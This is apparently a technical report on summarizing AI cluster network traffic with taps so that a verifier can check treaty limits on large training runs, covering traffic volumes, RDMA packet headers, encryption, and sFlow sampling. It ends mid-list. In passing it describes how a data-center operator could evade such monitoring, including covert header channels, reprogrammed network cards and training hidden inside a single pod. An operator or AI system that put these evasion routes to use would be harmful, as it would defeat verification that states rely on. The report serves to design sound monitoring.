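# Summarizing AI cluster network traffic on site to verify limits on large-scale training

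## What travels between the chips of an AI cluster, and what would a treaty monitor want to know?

An AI cluster consists of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs or TPUs, that do the computing for AI models) and the fabric, the high-speed network that joins them. Developers train the largest models on thousands of accelerators that work on one job for weeks or months, constantly exchanging data. Meta's *Networking at the Heart of AI* (2025) describes a move from clusters of 4,000 GPUs to 24,000 and then 129,000 in less than two years. If states agreed to limit training on this scale, each would want to check on the others. They could gather some of the evidence with a tap, a device that copies or inspects the traffic on a network link.

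Research on such checks borrows two terms from computer security. The prover runs the data center and wants to show that it complies, and the verifier checks whether it does. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover declares what its accelerators ran. The verifier then has to establish that the declaration is accurate and that the accelerators did no other large job, meaning one that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a fairly direct test of the declared work, in which small segments of the claimed training run are re-run in a data center that both sides trust to see whether the results match. This test cannot rule out undeclared work. Network taps could help with that, because a hidden training run would normally need the network too.

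Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: taps, security features inside the chips, sensors for quantities such as power draw, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Many of the technologies still have to be built and stress-tested. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but probably could after a few years of serious effort.

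### Three kinds of traffic

Data in an AI data center travels between accelerators, between accelerators and storage, and between the building and the outside world. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes what a monitor could learn from each kind of traffic.

Traffic between accelerators is by far the heaviest and consists of raw numbers, the intermediate results that one chip needs from another. Storage traffic brings in training data and carries out checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model), so it shows which datasets a job reads and when it saves its progress. Traffic with the outside world, which network engineers call "north-south", includes users' prompts, the model's answers and the operators' commands. Engineers call all traffic inside the building "east-west".

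The wiring does not always follow these divisions. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta built a backend network for training traffic alone and a separate frontend network for loading data, saving checkpoints and logging. Other operators combine or separate the networks differently, so a verifier would have to trace every path in a given building before deciding where to place the taps.

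In theory, perfect monitoring of the north-south links would be enough, because every instruction to the cluster and every result has to enter or leave the building over them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a gateway for these links in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The gateway makes the results of a covert job hard to smuggle out, though they acknowledge that it does not directly prevent the job. Taps on the fabric, which the accelerators use to work together, would add a second defense.

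Those taps can miss data exchanged between accelerators in one server or, in newer designs, one rack, because it travels over short copper links and a simple optical tap works only on glass fiber. Google's TPU pods can hold more than 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya points out that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one pod without sending data past taps placed only between pods.

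### Packets and flows

Data crosses the fabric in packets. Each packet has a header, which holds addressing and control fields, and a payload, which is the data it carries. Sending a few hundred megabytes of results takes tens of thousands of packets or more. A flow is all the packets within some period that share chosen header fields, such as source and destination.

On most computers, the operating system handles incoming and outgoing packets and copies their data, which is too slow at hundreds of gigabits per second. AI clusters therefore use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data directly from one machine's memory to another's. InfiniBand is a dedicated network technology with built-in RDMA. RoCEv2, the protocol Meta chose, provides RDMA over Ethernet by wrapping each RDMA message in ordinary internet packets. According to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani,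 Gu and colleagues, 2026), standard packet-inspection tools can often read RoCEv2 traffic, but the proprietary links inside a server reveal little to an outside observer. Each endpoint of a RoCEv2 or InfiniBand connection is a queue pair, which has its own number in the packet header.

### One training step

A language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the layers and the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one). In the backward pass, the computation runs through the layers in reverse to produce a gradient for every weight, which measures how the prediction error would change if that weight changed. The training program then updates the weights and repeats the process with new text. Training on a single accelerator does not require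 sending any of this data over the network.

In data parallelism, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and computes gradients on its own share of the batch. The copies have to stay identical, so before each update the accelerators run an operation called all-reduce, which sums their gradients over the network and gives every accelerator the result.

Avesani and colleagues work through an example with eight accelerators and a small model of 128 million weights. Each accelerator processes 65,536 tokens per step. Its gradients, at two bytes each, come to 256 MB. In the common ring version of all-reduce, the accelerators form a circle and cut the gradients into as many pieces as there are accelerators. The pieces travel around the circle once while each accelerator adds its own values, and then the finished sums travel around again until everyone has all of them. With p accelerators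 and M bytes of gradients, each accelerator sends

2 × (p − 1)/p × M bytes,

which is 448 MB in this case. As p grows the figure approaches 2M and stays there, so adding accelerators barely changes what each one sends. On the GPU used in the example, the computing for one step takes roughly 0.6 seconds, and a 400 Gb/s network port could send the 448 MB in about 9 milliseconds: a long silence, then a short burst at full speed. Real systems blur this picture somewhat, because they start sending gradients before the backward pass is over.

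Large models do not fit on one accelerator. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 GB at two bytes each, and training often needs four to ten times that much memory. Developers therefore also divide the model. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different accelerators, so a 96-layer model might occupy eight accelerators with twelve layers on each. Each accelerator sends its output, the activations, to the next one in the forward pass, and the corresponding gradients come back in the backward pass. The traffic runs only between neighbors in the chain. For the small model above, it comes to about 50 MB in each direction for every batch of 32 text sequences.

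Tensor parallelism splits the work inside each layer, which takes four all-reduce operations per layer in every step, sometimes only a millisecond or two apart, so developers usually keep it within a server. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* that tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the bytes exchanged in models of 39 to 145 billion weights. Where that traffic stays inside the servers, a tap on the fabric captures less than 1% of what the accelerators send one another in models like these. The gradient sums and pipeline transfers still cross the fabric, and they follow the timing of the run.

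Some models also use expert parallelism. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few specialized parts of a layer, called experts. The experts sit on different accelerators, so every accelerator in the group may have to send data to every other.

Developers combine these methods, which produces unusually regular traffic. At Meta, Gangidi and colleagues observed few flows, repetitive patterns, and bursts that switched on and off within milliseconds and could reach the full speed of the network card. In jobs on 128 GPUs, each accelerator used an average of only four queue pairs for all-reduce, and fifteen for operations in which every accelerator sends to every other. The pauses in traffic are shorter in large production jobs than in the small example above. In five such jobs that Li and colleagues analyzed, on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, communication took up as much as 20%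 to 55% of each step, depending on the model.

Li and colleagues also showed that, for models without experts, they could calculate before the run began which accelerators would send data to which, and how many bytes. They needed only the model's design and the way the developer had divided it among the accelerators. For models with experts, the calculation predicts only part of the traffic, because each token's route depends on the text. A verifier could in principle make the same calculation from a prover's declaration and compare the result with the traffic. Published technical reports often leave out how the developer divided the model, as Avesani and colleagues note, so an agreement would have to require provers to declare it.

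### How serving a model differs

Once a model is trained, the same hardware can serve it to users. Serving has no backward pass, so there are no gradients to add up and no weights to update. The cluster first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). The load during decode is hard to predict because answers vary in length (*BanaServe*, 2025). Serving also sends a steady stream of tiny messages out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each output token leaves in its own message, with about 200 bytes of packaging around it.

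Serving a model also sends traffic between chips. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes systems that run prefill and decode on separate accelerators and spread a model's experts over several GPUs. A monitor that treated all traffic between accelerators as training would therefore raise constant false alarms. The number of accelerators working together is a better guide. In the setup that Cankaya cites, the Chinese developer DeepSeek spread one decode unit over 18 servers, or 144 accelerators at eight per server. An operator with more users can add more such units, which have little reason to synchronize with one another. Meta, by comparison, trained a large version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs as a single job.

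According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), monitors can currently tell training from serving, but the two may become harder to separate as they converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model generates answers and then trains on those answers. Meta lists reinforcement learning among the workloads that expanded rapidly on its clusters in 2025.

### What the monitor wants and what the developer hides

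A verifier who is looking for a large undeclared training run has four questions about the accelerators.

1. How many are working together? No single exchange gives the answer. Gangidi and colleagues report that even in a job on tens of thousands of GPUs, the largest group taking part in one joint operation numbers in the hundreds. The monitor has to notice that the groups overlap and add up to one job.
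2. For how long? A thousand accelerators that run together for an afternoon may be testing a new switch. Thousands that do so for months are what an agreement would be about, and the number of chips multiplied by the time puts a ceiling on the amount of computing.
3. In what rhythm? The same burst, repeated at the same interval across the whole group, points to training. Traffic that rises and falls with users' requests points to serving.
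4. How much do they exchange? The volume helps to distinguish one joint job from many small ones that happen to run side by side, and the verifier can hold it against the volume that the declared work should produce.

All four concern who sends, when, and how many bytes. None requires the content of a payload.

The developer's secrets are its model weights, training data, model designs and training methods, and the text its customers send. The same machines may also run military or intelligence work that a state wants to keep secret. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the openness needed to demonstrate its compliance would make it less safe.

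Much of this is in payloads. Weights travel to storage in checkpoints, training data comes back from storage, and customers' text arrives over the north-south links. A monitor that discards payloads discards all three. Model design and training methods are harder to protect because they shape the traffic itself, and the calculation that predicts traffic from a design can also be reversed. In the eight-accelerator example, anyone who knew the group size and the two-byte format and counted 448 MB sent per accelerator per step could work out that the model has 128 million weights. So part of the answer to the fourth question on the verifier's list is something the developer wants to hide.

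Recording all the traffic to analyze later would not work either. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, and the drive would hold every secret just listed. The device at the tap has to reduce the traffic, at the full speed of the wire, to a summary that the verifier can still use to answer its questions and that reveals as little else as possible.

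## How much data would full capture of a cluster network produce?

Network engineers measure speed in bits per second, while storage engineers measure capacity in bytes of eight bits each. A 400 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) link carries up to 50 gigabytes (GB) per second in each direction, or 180 terabytes (TB) an hour. Six such links carry up to 1,080 TB an hour in one direction, which is more than a petabyte (PB, 1,000 TB). Baker and colleagues estimate that one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, which fits these numbers if the tap handles between 2 and 200 streams of 50 GB per second.

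### The reference cluster

To estimate the data from a whole cluster, we can use a reference cluster of 16,384 accelerators, each with one 400 Gb/s network port. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, on up to that many GPUs with links of that speed.

The total volume depends on how long that run lasted, and published figures differ slightly. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), puts it at about 54 days. Meta's own numbers imply a longer run. At 400 trillion operations per second on each of 16,384 GPUs, a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations takes 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days, even without interruptions.

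If every accelerator sent data at full speed, and a monitor recorded each packet once, the total would be

16,384 × 50 GB/s = 819 TB/s,

or about 2.9 exabytes (EB, 1,000 PB) an hour. This is a ceiling, since the ports are quiet for part of each training step.

### How busy the links are

Few direct measurements of average load exist, but those available suggest it is a small fraction of the maximum. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that network cards in a cluster called Seren were idle more than 60% of the time and, when active, rarely used more than 25% of their maximum speed. Using at most 25% of that speed for less than 40% of the time gives an average of roughly 10% or less. A single large run could load the network more heavily, because Seren also ran many small jobs and some of its GPUs were idle.

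*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports measurements of large jobs on a cluster of 800 GPUs. In the busiest minute on any single port, traffic averaged 22.6 GB/s for a job on 64 servers and 18.9 GB/s for a job on 32 servers, counting both directions. Each port can carry 100 GB/s across both directions combined, so even the busiest minute used only about a fifth of the capacity. Averaging over a minute hides short bursts at full speed, but it does not change the number of bytes.

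A third estimate comes from applying the method of Avesani and colleagues to the Llama 3 run. Meta divided each copy of the model among 128 GPUs, so each GPU held about 3.2 billion weights. In every step, each GPU sends gradients for those weights at four bytes apiece and weights at two bytes apiece, about 19 GB in all. The transfers between pipeline stages add roughly 1 to 9 GB, depending on how finely Meta interleaved the layers. (This assumes that the eight GPUs of a server divide each transfer among themselves.)

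One step covered about 16.8 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so at Meta's reported speed a step lasted 6.2 seconds. Each GPU sent 20 to 27 GB per step, or 3.2 to 4.4 GB/s, which is 6% to 9% of its port's capacity.

Ten percent is thus a fair round figure for the average load from a large model without mixture-of-experts layers. At that load the reference cluster sends 82 TB/s, which is 295 PB an hour or 7.1 EB a day. Mixture-of-experts models can raise the load because they send tokens between servers within each layer. Measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that the average load is at most 55% of the ceiling. Communication took up to 55% of each step in their production jobs, and the load would average that much only if all of the communication crossed the fabric at full speed.

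### Recording the same packet more than once

A packet usually crosses several links, and a poorly designed monitor would record it on each one. Meta's cluster has three tiers of switches. A rack switch connects 16 GPUs in two servers, cluster switches join 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and aggregation switches join eight pods. A packet between two racks in the same pod passes through three switches, and a packet between pods passes through five. *Switching Efficiency* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same counts for networks of this kind. Recording the output of every switch would therefore store three to five copies of most packets. At 10% load, the reference cluster would produce 246 to 410 TB/s of recordings, compared with 82 TB/s if each packet were recorded once.

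The verifier can avoid most of this by tapping one tier in one direction. In a network like Meta's, the natural links to tap are those between the rack switches and the cluster switches above them. Gangidi and colleagues report that GPUs connect to their rack switch over copper, while the links above it use single-mode fiber, which suits optical taps. A monitor that records only upward traffic captures each packet once, except for packets between the two servers in a rack, which never reach these links.

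According to the web page *meta's h100 clusters*, Meta installed twice as much capacity between the rack and cluster switches as the GPUs can use, to reduce congestion. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs therefore has 32,768 links of 400 Gb/s from rack switches to cluster switches. The extra links increase the number of fibers to tap but not the amount of traffic.

Tapping only the top tier would produce less data, at most 117 TB/s, because Meta gave that tier a seventh of the capacity that full-speed traffic between pods would need. But like taps between Google's pods, these taps would miss traffic that stays within a pod, which could include all the traffic from a job of up to 3,072 GPUs. Meta's scheduler is also designed to keep traffic between pods low.

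### Faster ports and larger sites

The data volume is proportional to the number of accelerators and the speed of their ports. xAI's Colossus 1 has 200,000 GPUs, and Ye and colleagues write about future clusters with a million. The table counts each packet once.

| Cluster | Ceiling per second | Ceiling per hour | Per hour at 10% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 400 Gb/s port | 50 GB | 180 TB | 18 TB |
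| Reference cluster | 819 TB | 2.9 EB | 0.29 EB |
| 16,384 accelerators, 800 Gb/s ports | 1.6 PB | 5.9 EB | 0.59 EB |
| 200,000 accelerators, 800 Gb/s ports | 20 PB | 72 EB | 7.2 EB |
| 1,000,000 accelerators, 800 Gb/s ports | 100 PB | 360 EB | 36 EB |

The last column assumes that accelerators with faster ports also compute faster. If an operator upgraded only the network, each step would produce the same number of bytes in shorter bursts, and the load would fall below 10%.

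Cankaya approached the same question from a smaller unit, a group of 32 servers with 256 GPUs of the type installed in Colossus 1. He estimated that the links joining one such unit to others could carry 204.8 terabits per second (Tb/s), which he obtained by multiplying eight switches by 64 ports by 400 Gb/s. He also counts 256 fiber links to tap, which is half the number of ports. The two figures agree if half the ports face outward and each link carries 400 Gb/s both ways:

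256 × 400 Gb/s × 2 = 204.8 Tb/s.

This is 12.8 TB/s in one direction. The reference cluster is the size of 64 such units, which again gives 819 TB/s (64 × 12.8 TB/s).

### Traffic with the outside world

Traffic in and out of the building is smaller by several orders of magnitude. Cankaya's estimate for it starts from a figure published by DeepSeek, whose servers each generate about 14,800 output tokens per second. If 26 of the unit's 32 servers generate answers and the other six process prompts, the unit produces about 385,000 tokens per second. He allows 250 bytes for the message that carries each token, so

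385,000 × 250 bytes = 96 megabytes per second,

or 0.77 Gb/s. Incoming prompts add only about 1.8 megabytes per second, because a whole prompt arrives in one message. A site with 200,000 accelerators has about 781 such units and would send roughly 600 Gb/s, no more than two 400 Gb/s links can carry.

Almost all of this data is packaging around the text. A token of English text averages four characters, so the text takes up less than 2% of the bytes. The packaging is repetitive and should compress well. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image model produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as a language model, though he notes that the packaging around streamed text narrows the gap considerably.

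Cankaya calls his figure a minimum for a site that only serves a model, and he had no measurements of the other traffic crossing the boundary of a real AI data center. He therefore also priced taps for 100 times as much traffic, 60 Tb/s. The hardware would cost about $885,000, around 0.01% of the price of the site. That covers inspecting and hashing the traffic as it passes, but not storing it.

### Traffic with storage

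Storage traffic comes in bursts. Cankaya cites documentation for DeepSeek's file system that shows a peak rate of about 40 GB/s and an average of about 3 GB/s. He therefore assumes that storage links average 6% of capacity and briefly reach close to 100%. One of his units has 128 storage ports of 200 Gb/s each, for a total of 25.6 Tb/s. He would build the taps to handle 12% of that, about 3 Tb/s, and share them among several units so that the bursts even out.

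The 6% figure is probably too high for a training cluster. Applied to 64 units, it gives an average of 12 TB/s, while Meta's storage system for Llama 3 can sustain 2 TB/s and reach 7 TB/s at its peak. Meta describes checkpoints as the main source of bursts. Each GPU saves up to 4 GB, so a full checkpoint from 16,384 GPUs is at most 66 TB. Writing that much takes about 9 seconds at the peak rate and 33 seconds at the sustained rate.

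### What storage can hold

Meta's storage system, which holds 240 PB on 7,500 servers, also shows how much of the network's traffic a large developer could keep. The reference cluster would produce 240 PB in less than five minutes at full line rate, or in 49 minutes at 10% load. Even at 10% load, the traffic would arrive 41 times faster than the system's disks can write. Matching that speed with the same equipment would take about 307,000 storage servers for a cluster of 2,048 GPU servers. Keeping all the traffic from a 67-day run at 10% load would require almost 2,000 times the system's capacity.

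Smaller clusters would also produce traffic faster than their storage could record it. The system that Konishi and colleagues describe has 2 PB of storage and wrote at most 263 gibibytes (282 GB) per second in their tests. At 10% load, its 800 GPUs would send 4 TB/s, 14 times that write speed. Even if the storage could keep up, it would fill in a little over eight minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 newer GPUs with a similar amount of storage and a write speed of 250 GB/s. If each GPU there has one 400 Gb/s port, traffic at 10% load would be ten times the write speed.

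The next table compares the three kinds of traffic in the reference cluster with Meta's 240 PB. The first row covers the case where the whole cluster serves users, the second where its storage runs at its sustained limit all day, and the third where the cluster trains one large model at 10% load.

| Traffic | Average rate | Volume per day | Time to fill 240 PB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside world | 6 GB/s | 0.5 PB | 15 months |
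| Storage | 2 TB/s | 173 PB | 33 hours |
| Between accelerators | 82 TB/s | 7,100 PB | 49 minutes |

Traffic with the outside world is small enough to record in full, provided Cankaya's minimum is roughly right. The prover would normally hold the recording, since it contains customers' text. With 100 times as much traffic, 240 PB of storage would fill up in four and a half days, and the prover would have to compress the recording or delete it after inspection.

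A second copy of all storage traffic would soon outgrow the storage system, but much of this traffic consists of files that the prover keeps anyway. The taps can therefore compute hashes, short fingerprints that a verifier can later use to check whether a file is the one that was sent. One 32-byte hash for every megabyte would reduce 2 TB/s to 64 megabytes per second, or 5.5 TB a day. Cankaya considers full hashing of storage traffic feasible, at roughly 0.3% to 0.5% of the cost of the data center. Like Meta's cluster, the two smaller clusters keep storage and training on separate networks, so a verifier can treat traffic differently depending on which cable carries it.

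Hashing every packet between accelerators would not solve the problem, because a hash is useful only if someone can later produce the original packet. Gradients and activations normally disappear within seconds, take up too much space to keep, and are difficult to recompute bit for bit. Cankaya proposes capturing a random 0.01% of this traffic in full, but that sample would not give the verifier a continuous view of which accelerators work together. To provide that view, the taps have to summarize all the traffic. If the parties set aside 2.4 PB, or 1% of Meta's storage, to record a 67-day run on the reference cluster, the summary would have to be about 200,000 times smaller than the traffic. The simplest step toward that reduction is to drop the payloads and store only the headers.

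## What is kept and what is lost when only packet headers are stored?

A monitor that stores only headers keeps the start of each packet and discards the rest, which network engineers call truncation. Switches already do this on a small scale. They typically send the first 64 bytes of a dropped packet to a monitoring device, according to the Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025), an industry group that writes standards for AI networks. Truncation involves no estimation because every packet leaves a record.

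### A RoCEv2 packet, byte by byte

The IBTA, the trade association behind both InfiniBand and RoCEv2, kept InfiniBand's transport header in RoCEv2 and replaced only the layers around it. With IPv4 and a payload of 4,096 bytes, a typical RoCEv2 packet is 4,158 bytes long.

| Bytes | Part | What a monitor learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | Ethernet header | Which two devices the packet is passing between |
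| 15–34 | IP header | Original sender, final receiver, packet length |
| 35–42 | UDP header | That this is RoCEv2 (destination port 4791) |
| 43–54 | Base Transport Header | Type of operation, connection, position in the sequence |
| 55–4,150 | Payload | The data itself |
| 4,151–4,158 | Two checksums of four bytes each | Whether the packet arrived undamaged |

The IP addresses are the most important part of the header. In a routed network each switch rewrites the Ethernet addresses, but the IP addresses normally stay the same from end to end. In the reference cluster, where every accelerator has its own port, a list of addresses is enough to work out which accelerators exchanged data.

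The UDP source port has no fixed meaning. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* describes it as a flow label that helps switches spread traffic over parallel paths. Cankaya warns that senders can use free header fields like this one as a covert channel. A verifier who has the headers can at least look for odd patterns.

The Base Transport Header (BTH) is specific to RDMA. DPDK's *rte_ib.h*, a file from an open-source toolkit for processing packets, gives its layout:

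| Byte of the BTH | Field | Use to a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operation code | Separates writes, reads and acknowledgements |
| 2 | Flags, padding, version | Padding gives the exact payload length |
| 3–4 | Partition key | Separates groups of machines that share the network |
| 5 | Congestion bits | Can show congestion |
| 6–8 | Destination queue pair | Identifies the connection at the receiving end |
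| 9 | Acknowledgement request | Shows when the sender wants confirmation |
| 10–12 | Packet sequence number | Reveals missing and repeated packets |

The operation code also marks the first, middle and last packets of a message. A one-mebibyte write appears as one first packet, 254 middle packets and one last packet, so the monitor can recover the size of every transfer. Code 0x81 marks a congestion notification, and a patch to DPDK's *ethdev* library lets operators pick out these packets.

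InfiniBand uses the same BTH as RoCEv2. According to Misguided Engineering's *Packet Structure*, an 8-byte local header comes before it, sometimes with a 40-byte global header in between. For traffic within one InfiniBand network, 20 bytes per packet can therefore be used to answer much the same questions as 54 bytes per RoCEv2 packet.

### Finding gaps in the capture

A sender normally adds one to the sequence number for each new packet on a connection. If the monitor's records for a connection run 1,000, 1,001, 1,004, two packets are missing. If 1,002 and 1,003 appear shortly afterwards, the network probably lost or delayed them before they reached the tap. If they never appear and the connection carries on normally, the receiver must have got them, so either the tap failed or the packets took another route. (Read requests are an exception. They reserve a number for each packet of the reply,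 so the requester's own numbers jump without any loss.)

Checking sequence numbers for gaps can miss unrecorded traffic. The sequence number has 24 bits, so it starts again after 16.8 million packets, which a connection using a whole 400 Gb/s port sends in 1.4 seconds. After a longer outage, the verifier cannot tell whether another 16.8 million packets, or several times that many, are also missing. Each 16.8 million could carry 69 GB of data. A connection that avoids the taps leaves no gap. The prover's own network cards assign the numbers, so a prover who could reprogram the cards at both ends could renumber packets to cover a gap.

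A newer protocol makes the check harder. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (May 2026) announced the release of Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), developed with Microsoft and four chipmakers. Converge Digest's *Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Redesigns Ethernet for 100,000 GPU AI Clusters* reports that MRC extends RoCE, can spread one transfer over hundreds of paths at once, and already runs on OpenAI's largest training clusters. The records from a single tap would then have gaps throughout, even when nothing is missing, so the verifier has to merge the records from all the paths before checking for gaps. In the reference cluster, that would mean merging records from at least the 32 links leading up from each rack.

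### How much space truncation saves

Ethernet adds 20 bytes of preamble and spacing to each packet, so a 4,158-byte packet occupies the wire for as long as 4,178 bytes take to send. At full speed, the reference cluster therefore sends

16,384 × 50 GB/s ÷ 4,178 bytes = 196 billion packets per second.

Keeping 64 bytes of each packet produces 12.5 TB/s, or 45 PB an hour, which is 1/65 of the full traffic. The monitor also needs an eight-byte timestamp on every record to study the traffic's timing patterns, which raises the total to 51 PB an hour.

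At 10% load, the headers take up about 4.5 PB an hour. Meta's storage system for Llama 3 could write that fast, using more than half of its sustained write speed, but its 240 PB would fill up in 53 hours. A 67-day run would produce 7.3 EB of headers, which would have to be made another 3,000 times smaller to fit into the 2.4 PB set aside in the previous section.

Storing only headers saves less space when packets are smaller, because the headers stay the same size while the payload shrinks. The figures in the table are for the reference cluster at full speed and exclude timestamps.

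| Payload per packet | Packets per second | Stored per hour | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 bytes | 196 billion | 45 PB | 65-fold |
| 2,048 bytes | 385 billion | 89 PB | 33-fold |
| 1,024 bytes | 741 billion | 171 PB | 17-fold |
| 256 bytes | 2.4 trillion | 558 PB | 5-fold |

The third row is a realistic case. RoCE payload limits are powers of two, so a network with the standard Ethernet limit of 1,500 bytes per packet uses payloads of at most 1,024 bytes. Even smaller packets are common between accelerators in the same rack. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026), a presentation by a Broadcom engineer, compares header formats for such links at payloads of 32 to 512 bytes. Acknowledgements also add records. They are barely longer than 64 bytes, so truncating them saves almost nothing, and if receivers acknowledged every packet separately, the number of records would nearly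 double.

### Where to cut

A monitor that stores the first 64 bytes of every packet is simple to build but a poor choice for secrecy. The headers of most RoCEv2 data packets end at byte 54, so the monitor would also store the first ten bytes of the payload. If the payload consists of two-byte weights, the monitor would store five of every 2,048 weights, or 22 with InfiniBand's 20-byte headers.

The first packet of an RDMA write has another 16 bytes of header, which contain a memory address, an access key and the length of the message. The key works somewhat like a password for the receiver's memory, so a monitor should not keep it.

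In other networks, 64 bytes is too few. The IETF's *SRv6 for AI Backends* (2026), an internet standards draft, describes how OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle run MRC. The sending network card writes the packet's route into an outer IPv6 header, which takes up 40 bytes. At least 62 bytes therefore come before the transport header, so a 64-byte record would end before the queue pair and sequence number. Keeping 128 bytes would leave room for a second IPv6 header inside the first, but the reference cluster would then produce almost 90 PB of records an hour.

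It would be better for the monitor to read the headers as they arrive, work out where they end, and store only the fields the parties have agreed on. This takes more logic at the tap than cutting every packet at the same length, though Cankaya considers header parsing at these speeds a solved problem.

### What disappears with the payload

An RDMA write has the same operation code whether it carries gradients, activations, weights or intermediate results from serving a model. Without the payload, a verifier can only infer what the data was from its size, its timing and the accelerators involved.

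The verifier also can't check the computation from headers alone. With the random full samples that Cankaya proposes, the verifier could re-run part of the declared work and compare the results with the sample, because a block of gradients is effectively unique to the model and training data that produced it. Suppose a prover declares a harmless model but secretly trains a forbidden one with the same design, divided among the accelerators in the same way. For a model without experts, the two runs would send the same number of bytes between the same accelerators, so the headers would match the declaration.

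Cankaya also suggests that the prover label each transfer with its job, layer and training step. These labels would make the records easier to interpret, but someone with only the headers could not check them. Keeping the packets' checksums would not help much, because checksums are designed to catch accidental errors, and a prover could easily construct different data with the same checksum.

The remaining data can still be sensitive. The headers preserve the exact byte counts that revealed the model's size in the eight-accelerator example. The addresses show which accelerators form groups, and therefore something about how the developer divided the model. The timestamps show how long each training step took and when the run stopped. *Export of RoCEv2 Base Transport Header (BTH) Information* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), which proposes including BTH fields in flow records, warns that queue pair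 numbers can leak sensitive details of a network's layout.

### What encryption hides

All of this assumes that the monitor can read the headers, which it probably can on most clusters. Cankaya wrote in April 2026 that most frontier AI computing ran on unencrypted internal networks, and that Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and AMD's accelerators did not encrypt the links between chips. NVIDIA is moving toward encryption, but Cankaya expected Rubin to be the earliest generation of its chips that could encrypt RDMA with little loss of speed.

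Network equipment already offers several kinds of encryption. Vaidya's August 2026 presentation lists MACsec, PSP and the Transport Security Sublayer (TSS) for AI networks. TSS is part of Ultra Ethernet, a newer alternative to RoCEv2. Rambus, which sells encryption designs to chipmakers, says that network cards supporting both Ultra Ethernet and RoCEv2 need IPsec as well, and MACsec if the customer requires it. The table gives the usual settings.

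| Encryption | Still readable | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec, on each link | Ethernet addresses, a packet counter | IP addresses, ports, BTH, payload |
| IPsec or PSP, between network cards | Ethernet and IP addresses, a label for the encrypted connection | RoCEv2 port, BTH, payload |
| TSS, most secure setting | Ethernet and IP addresses, a group number, a packet counter | Ultra Ethernet's transport headers, payload |
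| TSS, more open setting | The same, plus some or all transport headers | Payload |

MACsec hides the most information from a monitor. On a link between a rack switch and a cluster switch, the readable Ethernet addresses belong to the two switches. A tap on that link can measure how much data leaves the rack, but not which of the rack's 16 accelerators sent it or where it is going. Switches decrypt the traffic on arrival, so the verifier could record headers inside them instead, but would then have to trust the switches.

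Encryption between network cards is a smaller problem, because the monitor can still see the sender, the receiver, the time and the number of bytes sent. Encryption hides the queue pair, the operation code and the RoCEv2 sequence number, so the monitor can no longer divide the traffic between two accelerators into separate connections and messages.

With TSS, the operator chooses where encryption starts. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium recommends leaving only the TSS header exposed for the best security, and its *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (July 2026) list no change to this setting. The header contains the number of the "secure domain", a group of endpoints that share a secret, which may be a clue to which accelerators belong to one job.

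It also contains a 48-bit packet counter, which could be more useful for finding gaps than RoCEv2's sequence number. At the reference cluster's full packet rate, the counter for one port would take about 270 days to run out. The encryption needs a new value for every packet that a sender encrypts under the same key, so the counter is not limited to one connection. If the card counts in steps of one, the difference between two readings is the number of packets sent between them. That number includes packets that stay within a rack and never reach a tap, so the verifier could see how many packets the taps missed. As with RoCEv2, the verifier would need assurance that the prover had not altered the card.

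If a verifier stores the encrypted start of each packet, the prover can sometimes help decrypt the hidden headers later. Cankaya notes that the operator usually holds the keys, unless they are locked inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that even its owner cannot read. The decrypted headers would still be weaker evidence than a complete packet, because truncation removes the code at the end of the packet that proves nobody has altered it.

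None of these methods reliably conceals the size and timing of packets, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium explicitly leaves such leaks outside its threat model. But the prover controls which other fields stay readable. An agreement that relies on headers would therefore have to specify the encryption settings on every tapped link, or require the prover to keep the keys.

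## How do sFlow and IPFIX summarize traffic, and how large are their errors?

Even without payloads, the data from a 67-day run would take up about 3,000 times the 2.4 PB set aside for it. Network operators face a milder version of this problem and have two standard tools for it. sFlow keeps the headers of a few randomly chosen packets. IPFIX combines the packets of each flow into a flow record, one line of data that gives the sender, receiver, times, and number of packets and bytes.

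### How sFlow works

An sFlow system consists of agents, which are small programs in the switches, and a collector, a central computer that receives their data. An agent can also run on a separate device, such as one attached to a tap. Phaal and Lavine (2004), in *sFlow Version 5*, designed the system so that one collector could serve tens of thousands of agents. It works as follows:

1. The switch sets a counter to a random whole number and lowers it by one for every packet. For a sampling rate of 1 in 100,000, the random numbers have to average 100,000. They could, for example, range evenly from 1 to 199,999.
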